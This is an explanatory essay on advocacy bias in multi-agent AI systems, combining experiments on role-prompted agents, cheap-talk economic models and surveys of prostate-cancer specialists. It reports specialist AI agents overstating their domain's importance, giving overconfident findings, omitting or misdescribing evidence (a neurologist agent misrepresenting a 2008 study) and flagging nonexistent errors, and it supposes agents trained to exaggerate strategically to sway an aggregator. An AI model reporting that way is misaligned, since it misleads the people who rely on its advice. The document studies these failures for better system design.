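# Advocacy bias in specialist AI agents and the recommendations built from their advice

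## What advocacy bias is and how it could be recognized

Many AI systems now answer a complicated question by splitting it among several specialist agents, each responsible for one domain, and then combining their reports into one recommendation. Advocacy bias is the amount by which the importance a specialist reports for its own domain exceeds the importance the evidence warrants. If combining the reports does not remove this bias, it distorts the recommendation.

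Suppose a company has to decide whether to ship a new version of its shopping app, and a coordinating program passes the question to three agents. The security agent finds that the login page permits unlimited password attempts, and reports that this alone should decide the matter, in favor of holding the release. The performance agent finds that search has become a third of a second slower, and reports that speed should decide, also in favor of holding. The usability agent finds the new checkout much easier to use, and reports that ease of use should decide, in favor of shipping today. When the program requests the percentage of the decision that should rest on each agent's own domain, the agents answer 60, 50 and 50 percent, respectively. Those shares add up to 160 percent, so the reports cannot all be right, though each may look sensible when read alone.

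Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system of roughly this kind in use at the internet infrastructure company. When an engineer proposes a code change, up to seven reviewing agents examine it for security, performance, documentation and other matters, and each grades its findings as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, reassesses the severity of the rest and posts one verdict. A single finding still rated critical after this reassessment blocks the change.

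### The parts of such a system

A specialist is a model or agent that answers questions in one domain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers can fine-tune it, prompt it or give it tools. A legal agent, for instance, might have access to a database of case law. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a general model further on material from the domain. A role prompt only adds an instruction such as "you are a cardiologist" before the question, without changing the model.

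*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews mixed results on whether role prompts improve answers. Some work reports better reasoning, while one study found that personas did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. A role prompt adds no facts about the case. So if a model doubles its rating of security when given the security role, either the role brought out relevant knowledge the model had not been using, or the rating changed for no good reason.

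The orchestrator hands out the subtasks and receives the reports. The aggregator turns the reports into one recommendation, and it can be a formula, a vote, another model, or a router (a component that weights or selects specialists for each input). Cloudflare's coordinator does both jobs. An orchestrator does not need expertise in the domains it consults. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for mining operations whose orchestrator plans, delegates and writes up the answer but does no domain analysis itself. Each answer cites a trace of the agents that the orchestrator called. An auditor can see from the trace which agents contributed, but would need another source to judge whether a contribution deserved the weight it got.

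### Reported minus warranted importance

Let $r_i$ be the importance weight that specialist $i$ reports for its own domain, and $w_i$ the weight that the evidence warrants, both as shares of the whole decision. The advocacy bias is

$$b_i = r_i - w_i.$$

If the security agent reports 0.60 and a careful analysis of the release would put security at 0.45, its bias is 0.15. When the domains between them cover the whole decision, the warranted weights add up to 1, which gives

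$$\sum_i b_i = \sum_i r_i - 1.$$

In the release example, the total excess is 0.60, or an average of 0.20 per agent, and it is larger if anything outside the three domains should count. Calculating this doesn't require knowing the right weights, but the total doesn't show which agents overstated theirs. Security may deserve its 60 percent, with the other two agents far off.

Specialists seldom report shares directly. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had agents rate three criteria for scheduling a clinic from 1 to 9. They then divided each average rating by the sum of the averages, so ratings of 9, 5 and 4 become weights of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. Cloudflare's severity grades serve a similar purpose without using numbers.

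The bias can take three forms, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. The most obvious form is when an agent gives its own domain too much weight, for example when the performance agent reports that a difference of a third of a second should decide the release.

Another is excess confidence in findings within the domain. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the findings it reports with 90 percent confidence are correct. Suppose the security agent gives a 90 percent chance that attackers will exploit the login flaw, which would cost $100,000, when the real chance is 30 percent. An aggregator that multiplies the stated chance by the cost will count an expected loss of $90,000 against the release instead of $30,000. The overconfidence triples the effect of the finding even if the agent gave security a fair weight.

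The remaining form is selective reporting of evidence that favors the domain. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the case of a child who develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection, a pattern whose cause medical specialties have disputed for decades. Agents with different role prompts saw the same record. The neurologist agent kept saying that a 2008 study refuted an infectious cause, a claim the study does not support. Omission can also happen earlier, when nobody collects the evidence. When the researchers asked the psychiatrist agent why it had not ordered a strep test, it answered, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician."

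Reported importance therefore has to include what a report conveys through its confidence and choice of evidence, as well as any weight it states. A study that collects only stated weights can miss most of the bias.

### Advice and representation

None of this is an error if the agent's job was to argue for one side. Lawyers work as both advisors and advocates, sometimes for the same client. The rules of professional conduct published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes distinguish an advisor, who gives the client an informed understanding of their rights and obligations, from an advocate, who "zealously asserts the client's position". People don't consider an advocate biased for leaving the other side to make its own best argument.

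Expert witnesses have the opposite duty. The Ministry of Justice rules for civil courts in England and Wales require experts to give objective, unbiased opinions and say they "should not assume the role of an advocate". Experts must consider facts that might detract from their opinions and make it clear when they cannot reach a definite opinion. Failures in these two duties closely match selective reporting and excess confidence, respectively. Experts must also make it clear when a question falls outside their expertise, and this duty applies to the weights given to different concerns. A security agent can judge how serious the login flaw is, but it goes outside its expertise when it decides how much security should count against speed and ease of use.

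Boresta and colleagues prompted their agents to represent stakeholders. One prompt begins "You represent the Intake/Patient perspective", and the scoring instructions include "Preserve your stakeholder perspective". An agent that then rates waiting time higher than the physician agent does is following its instructions. The study gives evidence of how strongly role prompts change weights, but the difference in weights between roles is not by itself a measure of error.

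Real prompts are often ambiguous. "You are the security reviewer" could ask an agent to give neutral advice on security or to represent security's interests, so a developer who wants advice may get advocacy. A design fault can also distort the recommendation even when every specialist behaves properly. This happens when the designer asks for representatives but the aggregator treats their arguments as neutral estimates.

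### What a convincing demonstration needs

The experimenter should start by giving the same model the same case under different roles. Two different models may disagree about a release for many reasons, but if one model changes how it weights the criteria when only the role changes, the role caused the change. Boresta and colleagues did this with one small model (Qwen3.5-4B), three role prompts and ten clinic descriptions. They computed a role differentiation score, which measures how much more weight an agent gives its own criterion than the other agents do. Fine-tuned specialists are harder to study this way because the natural comparison is with the general model before tuning, and tuning changes knowledge as well as emphasis.

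The comparison should also include a run with no role. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning (reasoning toward a conclusion fixed in advance) using models with no persona. The models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern. It is a guess that this carries over from politics to professional domains, but if it does, a tilt that appears only under a role prompt probably comes from the role. The no-role run still can't serve as a standard of truth, because the general model may itself be biased.

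The wording of the question has to stay fixed as well. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, concluded that differences in procedure explained why earlier studies disagreed about whether managers see mainly their own department's problems. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Role-prompted models are similarly sensitive to wording. In one of the experiments by Moore and colleagues, the infectious cause came up sooner when the model was asked to list ten diagnoses before giving any opinion on that cause, with the rest of the simulation unchanged.

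Establishing a benchmark for the warranted weight is the hard part. Differences between roles show only that at least one agent's weights are wrong. Boresta and colleagues acknowledge that no external reference exists for the weights their agents produce, and they use only internal checks such as consistency. An experimenter could create a benchmark by generating artificial releases whose later costs follow a known formula, showing the agents the evidence, and comparing their weights with the formula's. A company could also calculate what share of its past losses came from break-ins, slow pages and abandoned checkouts, though the past may be a poor guide to a release with an unusual flaw.

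Any benchmark must also define its units. The clinic study measured patient waiting against a scale of 120 minutes, and provider idle time and overtime against 60 minutes each. The prompts didn't include those figures, so the agents rated the importance of each criterion without knowing how many minutes a unit of it represented. "Security deserves 45 percent" is similarly unclear unless someone states the range of security outcomes it covers.

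Last, the experimenter has to check whether the final recommendation changed, because biased weights affect some decisions more than others. Suppose each of the three release agents gives 0.6 to its own domain and 0.2 to each of the others, and the aggregator averages the three sets. Each domain then gets one third, whatever the evidence. The biases cancel if the domains deserve equal weight, but if security deserves 0.7, the average gives it less than half of that, even though the security agent did not overstate its domain's importance. Under a rule like Cloudflare's, where one critical finding can block a change, inflated grades do not cancel, because they all favor holding the release unless the coordinator lowers them.

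Weights can also shift without changing the decision, and a small shift can change the decision when the options are nearly equal. In the clinic study, the average weights after the agents had exchanged arguments led to the same schedule in three of the four clinic conditions. In a companion experiment on emergency department plans, Boresta and colleagues inferred how much weight an agent with the operations role put on waiting time. Two of the estimates, 0.645 and 0.662, fall on either side of 0.658, the point at which the preferred plan changes. The two plans differ by eight opening hours a week and about one minute of average waiting, and their overall scores are 0.2 percent apart at the higher estimate. Unless the options differ enough to matter in practice, a changed recommendation is not evidence that the bias matters.

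### Ordinary error and self-preference

A specialist that is simply bad at its job will also misjudge importance, but its mistakes should either scatter in both directions or look much the same whatever role it has. Advocacy bias changes with the role, so a model that overrates security as the security agent should overrate usability as the usability agent.

Some striking behavior looks less like advocacy by this standard. In the simulations by Moore and colleagues, agents of every specialty assumed that an infection-triggered diagnosis required a current strep infection, and agents often took a study's failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. The neurologist agent's misuse of the 2008 study may be the same mistake. Cloudflare reports that its specialist prompts produce a "firehose" of speculative warnings without explicit limits on what to flag. But its earlier attempt, a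 single generic prompt, had also produced many vague suggestions, some of them about errors that did not exist, so these models seem prone to over-reporting with or without a specialty.

General overconfidence is a similar confound. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores agents predicted for themselves on long tasks with the scores they achieved, and found the agents overconfident on average. Overconfidence in a security agent is therefore not by itself evidence of advocacy bias, and should be compared with the same model's confidence outside its assigned domain. The paper also tested agents on astronomy questions where a specialist model, AstroSage, was weaker than the agent's underlying general model. The agents still used AstroSage in 99.8 percent of runs. This is deference by the agent consulting the specialist, and it could happen even if the specialist's reports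 were entirely fair.

Self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favor its own outputs, is easier to confuse with advocacy bias, and research on it offers a control worth copying. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a judge favored its own answer over a better one, then substituted an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge favors the substitute just as strongly, the preference comes from uncertainty about the question rather than from authorship. Across four reproduced studies, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of measured self-preference on average. Some self-preference often remained. For the Gemma 2 9B model on one data set, measured self-preference fell from 43.5 to 22.9 percent with this control.

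The same subtraction would work for specialists. A tester could give the security agent and the performance agent the same two doubtful findings, one from each domain and matched in quality. Any misjudgment the agents share reflects difficulty with doubtful findings, and any extra weight each gives the finding from its own domain may be advocacy bias.

A security agent that stands by a security finding might be favoring its domain or only its own work, so a test for advocacy bias needs to control for authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were scoring. When selections carried labels, judges raised scores for those marked as their own and lowered scores for those marked as another's, regardless of who had actually made them. A test can separate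 favoring the domain from favoring one's own work by removing the names, provided that it includes security findings from other agents and usability remarks from the security agent.

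## What theory predicts when interested experts advise a decision-maker

Economic theory suggests that overstatement does harm even if the aggregator knows about it and discounts it, at least when the expert adapts to the discounting. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk, which is advice that the listener can't verify and that has no direct effect on the expert's payoff. They showed that an expert whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect report only the range in which the truth lies.

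### One expert

Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works through the simplest version. An expert observes a number $m$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The decision-maker hears the message and chooses an action $y$. The payoffs of the decision-maker (R, for receiver) and the expert (S, for sender) are

$$u_R = -(y-m)^2, \qquad u_S = -(y-m-b)^2.$$

The decision-maker therefore wants $y=m$, while the expert wants $y=m+b$, and both know $b$. For the app release, $m$ could be the weight security deserves in the decision, and $b$ the extra weight the security agent wants it to have.

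Exact reports can't last under these conditions. If $b$ is 0.1 and the decision-maker believes every report, an expert who observes 0.5 will report 0.6. Once the decision-maker starts subtracting 0.1, the expert will report 0.7, and so on. Only vaguer messages are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behavior (economists call this an equilibrium).

Suppose the messages divide the line from 0 to 1 into $N$ intervals with cutoffs $a_0=0, a_1, \dots, a_N=1$. A decision-maker who learns only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. An expert who observes exactly $a_i$ must be indifferent between naming the interval below and the one above, since otherwise experts just to one side of the cutoff would switch. The expert's ideal action, $a_i+b$, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives

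$$a_{i+1}-a_i = (a_i-a_{i-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the previous one. The $N$ lengths sum to 1, so $Na_1+2N(N-1)b=1$. Because $a_1$ must be positive, $2N(N-1)b$ must be below 1.

With $b=0.1$, that expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the expert can communicate at most two. The cutoff between them is 0.3. The decision-maker chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An expert who observes 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices.

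The discounting removes the tilt, since the average action is 0.5, the same as the average of $m$. But the decision-maker can no longer distinguish 0.35 from 0.95. The average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no advice and zero with honest advice. The expert is also worse off, with an average loss of 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the expert can't communicate anything.

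A finer reporting scale doesn't help if the bias is too large. At a bias of 0.1, a scale with three grades, like Cloudflare's critical, warning and suggestion, would carry no more information than one with two. A third grade adds information only if the bias is below about 0.083.

A biased expert is more likely to answer honestly when a question has few possible answers. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an expert who observes 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is only 1/16 from the expert's ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would move the action further from the expert's ideal than the truth would, so the expert does better by being honest. By this logic, a mildly biased security agent is more reliable on whether the login page limits password attempts than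 on how serious the flaw is.

A decision-maker who can commit to a rule in advance can instead let the expert choose within limits. Wolitzky reports that the best such rule in this model lets the expert pick any action up to a cap of $1-b$. With $b=0.1$, the expert picks an action 0.1 higher than the decision-maker would like whenever $m$ is below 0.8, and picks 0.9 otherwise. The average squared error is about 0.009, less than a third of the error under cheap talk, so a decision-maker can do better by accepting a small, known bias than by trying to resist it.

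### Several experts who know the same things

Whether a second expert helps depends on which way the two experts lean. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers two experts who both know the state and speak in turn, with everyone hearing both. If they lean the same way, the decision-maker should listen only to the less biased one. In one example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Consulting only the less biased expert gives an average squared error of 0.0083, and consulting only the more biased one gives 0.0332. When both speak and both messages affect the decision, the lowest possible error is 0.0247, about three times the error from consulting the less biased expert alone.

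Reporting in turn is part of the problem. If both experts report at the same time and the decision-maker acts on the lower figure, neither gains by exaggerating, because the other's honest figure will be lower. If one reports first, it can exaggerate slightly, and the other will go along because it also prefers a higher action. Agents that deliberate before reporting could lose the safeguard of simultaneous reports in the same way.

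Experts who lean in opposite directions are more useful. Suppose one expert wants a lower action than the decision-maker does, and the other wants an action higher by $b$. The decision-maker asks the low-leaning expert first and follows its recommendation unless the high-leaning expert recommends an action at least $2b$ higher. If the low-leaning expert understates the truth, the other will push the action above the truth, which the low-leaning expert likes even less. With $b=0.1$, this procedure reveals the exact truth whenever it is below 0.8. It fails if both experts are extremists, with biases of at least 0.5 in this model. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that rebuttals can lead to full revelation when the experts lean in opposite directions.

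For the app release, this is a reason to value the usability agent, which favors shipping while the other two favor holding. But the result doesn't apply directly, because the three agents have examined different things.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a decision depends on more than one unknown quantity, two or more experts can generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. As Wolitzky explains, the decision-maker asks each expert only about matters in which it has no stake. If the security agent wants to inflate only security and the performance agent only speed, the decision-maker would ask the security agent about speed and the performance agent about security. Neither agent gains by lying, and their answers together cover both domains.

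This is close to the opposite of how specialist systems work, and it requires agents that know each other's domains. Wolitzky describes later work by Ambrus and Takahashi in which the method also fails because the possible states are bounded, so a high value of one quantity can rule out a high value of another. Importance weights have this property because they must add up to 1. A security agent asked about speed could understate its weight to leave more for security. According to Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2018), Battaglini showed in 2004 that full revelation is impossible when experts observe the facts with independent errors, regardless of the number of experts or dimensions.

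The decision-maker could also compare reports and respond to any disagreement with an action that both experts dislike. This works only if the experts' knowledge overlaps. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) points out that an inconsistency proves someone is misreporting if the experts' information is perfectly correlated, but that comparing reports can't detect misleading advice if their information is uncorrelated. For example, a report that the search page is slow can't be used to check a report that the login page is secure.

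### Experts who each hold a separate piece

Valsecchi describes a model that Wolinsky published in 2002, in which many experts share a bias, each has independent evidence, and the decision-maker must choose between two actions. The decision-maker sorts the experts into groups. Experts can confer only within their group, and each group sends one report. A report matters only when the other reports leave the decision so close that one more could change it, so each group chooses its report with that case in mind. As a result, the decision-maker gets more information than the experts would like to reveal.

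*Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to that of specialist agents. It opens with a chief executive evaluating a new product, who must learn about demand from the marketing manager and costs from the production manager. Neither manager's report can confirm or refute the other's. In the formal model, the experts all lean toward accepting a proposal, and the decision-maker announces in advance how the decision will depend on their reports.

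A small case shows how this can work. Two experts each hold one piece of information, worth −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and accepting the proposal gives the decision-maker the sum of the two. The experts get that sum plus 3, so they always prefer acceptance. A single expert who knew both pieces would recommend acceptance no matter what, and the advice would be worthless. With the information divided, the decision-maker can use the following rule:

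- reject if the reported sum is negative;
- accept if it is zero;
- accept with probability one third if it is positive.

Rejecting many of the best proposals removes the experts' incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an expert reports a value one step too high. The lie matters in only two cases, which are equally likely. If the true sum is −1, the proposal is accepted instead of rejected, and the expert gains 2. If the true sum is 0, the chance of acceptance falls from certainty to one third, and the expert loses two thirds of 3, which is also 2. The expert therefore gains nothing on average by lying.

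The decision-maker's average payoff under this rule is 4/27, or about 0.15. A more complicated rule raises it to 10/63, or about 0.16. With honest experts the average payoff would be 4/9, or about 0.44, so dividing the information recovers only about a third of its value.

Best and colleagues also let the number of experts grow while holding the total amount of information fixed, so each expert knows less. The optimal rule then accepts when the reported total is moderately high but rejects when it is extremely high, which penalizes excessive agreement in the direction the experts favor. The decision-maker's payoff never approaches what honest advice would give, however many experts there are. In an extension with two groups whose biases are 0.1 and 0.3, the optimal rule gives more weight to the less biased group.

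Specialist agents fit this setup in that each may hold information the others lack. They fit less well because the experts in the model all lean toward acceptance, whereas the release agents have different biases, and because the main result concerns a large population of experts, not one agent per domain. A company would also have to be willing to reject some releases because every agent supported them too strongly.

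### The case for advocates

Some economists have argued that a decision-maker can gain from partisan advice, or even from creating it on purpose. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) summarizes two lines of this work. In the first, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume that interested parties can be vague but can't make false statements. A skeptical listener can then learn the whole truth by interpreting anything vague in the way least favorable to the party's case. Suppose the performance agent wants slowdowns to look large and reports that search is "at least a tenth of a second slower". The skeptic assumes exactly a tenth, so if the real figure is a third of a second, the agent is better off reporting that. In some cases competition between the parties has the same effect even when the listener isn't skeptical.

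Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) examined who collects the evidence. Suppose a company rewards a single investigator only when the findings move the decision. An investigator who has found a strong reason to ship has little incentive to look for an equally strong reason to hold, because the two would cancel out and leave no reward. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes its way, both have a reason to keep searching. The company gets a fuller set of facts, even though neither advocate is neutral.

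Both arguments rest on demanding conditions. The listener must be able to check the facts, each side must have a capable advocate, and the aggregator must treat the reports as arguments. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two opposed advocates who know the truth and can lie, but who bear a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The decision-maker chooses between two options. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision-maker still always chooses correctly, but Vaccari argues that these depend on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible ones, the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time, although both advocates are honest when the case is extreme enough.

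Vaccari applied this to courts. Shin (1998) had found that an adversarial procedure always beats an inquisitorial one when the facts are fully verifiable, but suspected that the result depended on that condition. Vaccari confirmed that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when the facts aren't fully verifiable.

For AI specialists, much therefore depends on whether someone checks the evidence. A security agent comes fairly close to Milgrom and Roberts's assumption if it has to supply the faulty line of code and a working attack, but not if it only reports "critical". The neurologist agent in the simulations by Moore and colleagues misdescribed a published study, and a reader suspicious of omissions would not catch that error without opening the study. Debate between AI models similarly relies on the hope that an opponent will expose such errors.

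### Averages and alarms

The decision-makers in these models reason perfectly about everyone's motives, whereas the simplest real aggregator just averages the reports. A hypothetical example can show when averaging works. Suppose the correct weights for security, speed and ease of use in the release decision are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each agent reports weights for all three domains, but adds 0.12 to the weight of its own domain and subtracts 0.06 from each of the others.

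| | Security | Speed | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Performance agent | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Usability agent | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average is exactly right because each domain's weight is raised by 0.12 once and lowered by 0.06 twice. If the company adds a second usability agent with the same bias, the averages become 0.485, 0.285 and 0.23. No agent has become more biased, but half of them now favor ease of use. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the agents represent a domain, its average weight differs from the correct weight by $0.06(3p-1)$, which is zero only when $p$ is one third.

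That shift can change the decision. Suppose shipping the app scores 10 points higher than holding it on ease of use, but 4 points lower on security and 1 point lower on speed. The warranted weights give shipping a score of −0.3, so the company should hold the release. The weights from four agents give it +0.075, so the company ships the app.

The exaggerations no longer cancel if the security agent exaggerates twice as much as the other two. The three-agent average then becomes 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18. They also don't cancel if the aggregator asks each agent only about its own domain. It then receives 0.62, 0.42 and 0.32, which become 0.456, 0.309 and 0.235 after dividing by their total of 1.36. The same exaggeration helps the least important domain most, because 0.12 is a larger fraction of 0.2 than of 0.5.

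An agent trying to influence the outcome has more reason to exaggerate as the panel grows, because each report has less effect on the average. To raise the average by 0.04, one agent has to add 0.12 to its report in a panel of three and 0.24 in a panel of six. Larger panels therefore don't necessarily prevent exaggeration.

A domain with no specialist loses the most weight. If the example had no usability agents, the remaining two reports would average 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, with the 0.14 going to ease of use. Both agents understate its weight, and no agent overstates it to compensate. If the aggregator collects only each agent's weight for its own domain, ease of use gets zero. Adding more security and performance agents can't fix this, even if the developer balances their numbers perfectly.

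Exaggerations don't cancel if the system escalates whenever any specialist raises an alarm, and each added agent makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose each agent has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless release, independently of the others. A system with three agents will escalate 14 percent of harmless releases, and one with seven will escalate 30 percent. If advocacy bias raises each agent's chance to 15 percent, those figures rise to 39 and 68 percent.

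Requiring every agent to raise an alarm before acting on it would remove most false alarms, much as acting on the lower of two figures defeats exaggeration in Krishna and Morgan's example. But this depends on the experts knowing the same things. If only the security agent can detect the login flaw, a decision-maker who waits for the usability agent to confirm it will miss the flaw.

### Which assumptions fit language models

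Some of the theory's assumptions fit specialist AI agents reasonably well. A model can write "critical" about as easily as "warning", and an orchestrator often can't verify the severity grade without redoing the specialist's work. Agents hold separate information if they have their own tools or databases, but not if they read the same files and differ only in their role prompts. When they read the same files, an aggregator can compare their accounts of the facts.

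The doubtful assumption is that the expert has a stable goal and chooses its reports to serve it. A language model with a security prompt may have nothing that corresponds to $b$. It may overstate the importance of security because the prompt makes security words and worries more likely, regardless of what the aggregator will do with the report. Moore and colleagues' agents responded to changes in a question's wording in a way that suggests a model's emphasis can be quite unstable.

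If the overstatement is a fixed habit, it does less damage than the cheap-talk model implies. When an agent adds 0.12 regardless of the response, the aggregator can subtract 0.12 without losing any precision. An unstable habit is harder to correct. If the agent adds 0.02 in half of all cases and 0.22 in the rest, depending on some detail of wording, subtracting the average of 0.12 still leaves an error of 0.10 every time.

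Rules that work by deterrence would also not work on such an agent. Rejecting a release because the reports are too favorable makes sense only if the prospect of rejection changes what the agents report. Otherwise, the company rejects good releases without any benefit.

Training could make the strategic models more relevant. If developers reward agents whenever the aggregator adopts their advice, the agents may learn whatever degree of exaggeration works on that aggregator, even if nobody gave them a goal of promoting their domain. Scoring rules and payments for accuracy are meant to discourage this. A tester could look for adaptation by discounting the security agent's reports, continuing to train the agent under the discount, and seeing whether its reported weights rise to compensate. An agent with a fixed habit of exaggerating would keep reporting the same weights.

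The theory also assumes that the decision-maker knows each expert's bias and accounts for it correctly. A language model that combines the experts' advice may have no information about the size or direction of those biases. It might then discount a fair report as heavily as an inflated one, which would shift influence from the honest specialist to the one that exaggerates.

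## Surveys and records of human specialists

The best measurements of how strongly human specialists favor their own field come from early prostate cancer. A urologist can remove the prostate, a radiation oncologist can irradiate it, or the patient can choose active surveillance (regular tests, with treatment only if the tumor progresses). Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, note that men with low- or intermediate-risk tumors live about as long with any of the three. This gives a rough benchmark, because survival can't justify a strong general preference for one treatment. Side effects do differ, though, and a particular patient may have good reasons to choose one over another.

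### What urologists and radiation oncologists recommend

For *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000), Fowler and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of American specialists in 1998. They received replies from 504 urologists (a 64 percent response rate) and 559 radiation oncologists (76 percent). For a moderately aggressive tumor in a man expected to live more than ten years, 93 percent of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72 percent of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiation were equivalent. If the treatments are equivalent, the urologists made most of the errors on this question. For most other combinations of tumor grade and blood test result, each group was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other group's.

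The two groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so their disagreement must have had another source, such as their beliefs about cure rates. Both favored watchful waiting only for some men with short life expectancies and very favorable tumors. A patient who consulted a specialist from each group would have heard arguments for surgery and for radiation, but probably few for waiting.

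Answers about imaginary patients may not match what doctors do in the clinic. Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by studying recordings of real appointments, made between 2010 and 2014 at two clinics of one hospital in the American Midwest. All 108 patients saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist, so differences between the specialties' patients can't explain the results. Coders ranked how favorably each doctor presented each treatment, with ties allowed. Urologists presented surgery most favorably, alone or tied, for 79 percent of patients, compared with 57 percent for radiation oncologists. Radiation ranked first or tied for first with 31 percent of patients when urologists presented it and 68 percent when radiation oncologists did. The specialties recommended active surveillance about equally often (31 percent for urologists and 35 percent for radiation oncologists).

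The urologist's and radiation oncologist's recommendations matched for only 31 percent of patients, but this figure overstates their conflict. The most common mismatch (23 patients) was a urologist recommending surgery while the radiation oncologist called surgery and radiation equally good. The urologist recommended surgery alone and the radiation oncologist recommended radiation alone in only 14 cases. Fifty-nine percent of patients had a treatment that both doctors had recommended, and 35 percent had a treatment that only one doctor had recommended.

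The design still leaves gaps because the urologist usually gave the diagnosis and saw the patient first, and a patient may have expressed different wishes at the second appointment. Doctors at one hospital may also not be typical, though a separate national survey, *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, also found urologists more likely to recommend surgery at every level of risk.

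### When the doctor is the patient

For *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions* (1990), Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock asked cancer specialists in Britain, Canada and the United States to imagine having the disease themselves. In the first round, 92 percent of the radiation oncologists chose radiation for an early prostate tumor and 79 percent of the American urologists chose surgery. Doctors earn no fee by choosing a treatment for themselves, so these answers suggest that they sincerely believed in what they offered, though fees could still have shaped those beliefs over a career.

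British urologists were an exception. Only 4 percent chose to have the prostate removed, while 44 percent chose radiation and another 44 percent a smaller operation to relieve symptoms. Being a urologist evidently isn't enough to produce a preference for major surgery. National custom and training probably matter a good deal, although British and American doctors also worked under different payment systems.

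The researchers then sent the specialists a summary of everyone's first answers, broken down by specialty and country, and asked again. This is close to one round of deliberation without the arguments. Most of the 157 who replied kept their original choice, and the share of radiation oncologists choosing radiation rose to 100 percent. More than 95 percent said they already knew that the treatment was controversial, so they may have learned little from the summary. Opinions moved more on advanced bladder cancer, where the share choosing a treatment that included chemotherapy rose from 28 to 43 percent. Among medical oncologists, whose specialty is drug treatment, it rose from 50 to 79 percent.

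### Radiation after surgery

Specialists disagree in a similar way about whether to give radiation after the prostate is removed but before there is any sign that the cancer has returned. Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013), in *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, surveyed Canadian specialists about a healthy 60-year-old man three months after surgery, varying only the laboratory findings on the removed tumor. Radiation oncologists were more likely to recommend radiation in every version, by an average of 27 percentage points.

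Specialty had the most influence when the findings were ambiguous. When several bad signs occurred together, both specialties commonly recommended radiation. For a low-grade tumor with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue and no other bad sign, 70 percent of radiation oncologists recommended it, compared with 21 percent of urologists. The urologists' answers also depended much more than the radiation oncologists' on whether there were cancer cells at the edge.

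Only 146 of the 586 doctors contacted took part (25 percent), and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Of the radiation oncologists, 93 percent worked at academic hospitals, compared with about half of the urologists. Expertise could also explain part of the difference. Lavallée and colleagues suggest that radiation oncologists were following a randomized trial in which early radiation improved survival, while urologists, who know how slowly the disease often progresses after surgery, worried about overtreatment. Two other trials had not confirmed the survival benefit, so it is unclear which group was closer to the truth. Competition for patients seems a weaker explanation here than in the choice of a first treatment, because the urologist has already operated.

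### The Ontario cohort

Wallis, Morton and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of selection and referral biases*, used medical records to compare the treatment of men in Ontario diagnosed between 2010 and 2013 with prostate cancer that had not spread to other organs. They matched 5,708 men who saw a radiation oncologist within 90 days with 5,708 managed only by a urologist. The matching accounted for age, income, year of diagnosis, risk category and other illnesses. Within a year, 83 percent of the first group had surgery or radiation, compared with 58 percent of the second.

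| Treatment within a year | Saw a radiation oncologist | Urologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 58.0% | 8.7% |
| Surgery | 25.4% | 48.9% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 42.5% |

The records don't include any advice, so they don't show whether radiation oncologists' advice caused this pattern. Men who had already decided on radiation had to see a radiation oncologist to get it, while men content with surveillance had little reason to go. Prescrire, a French medical journal, also reports that referral depends more on the urologist's opinion and the distance to the nearest radiation facility than on the patient's condition.

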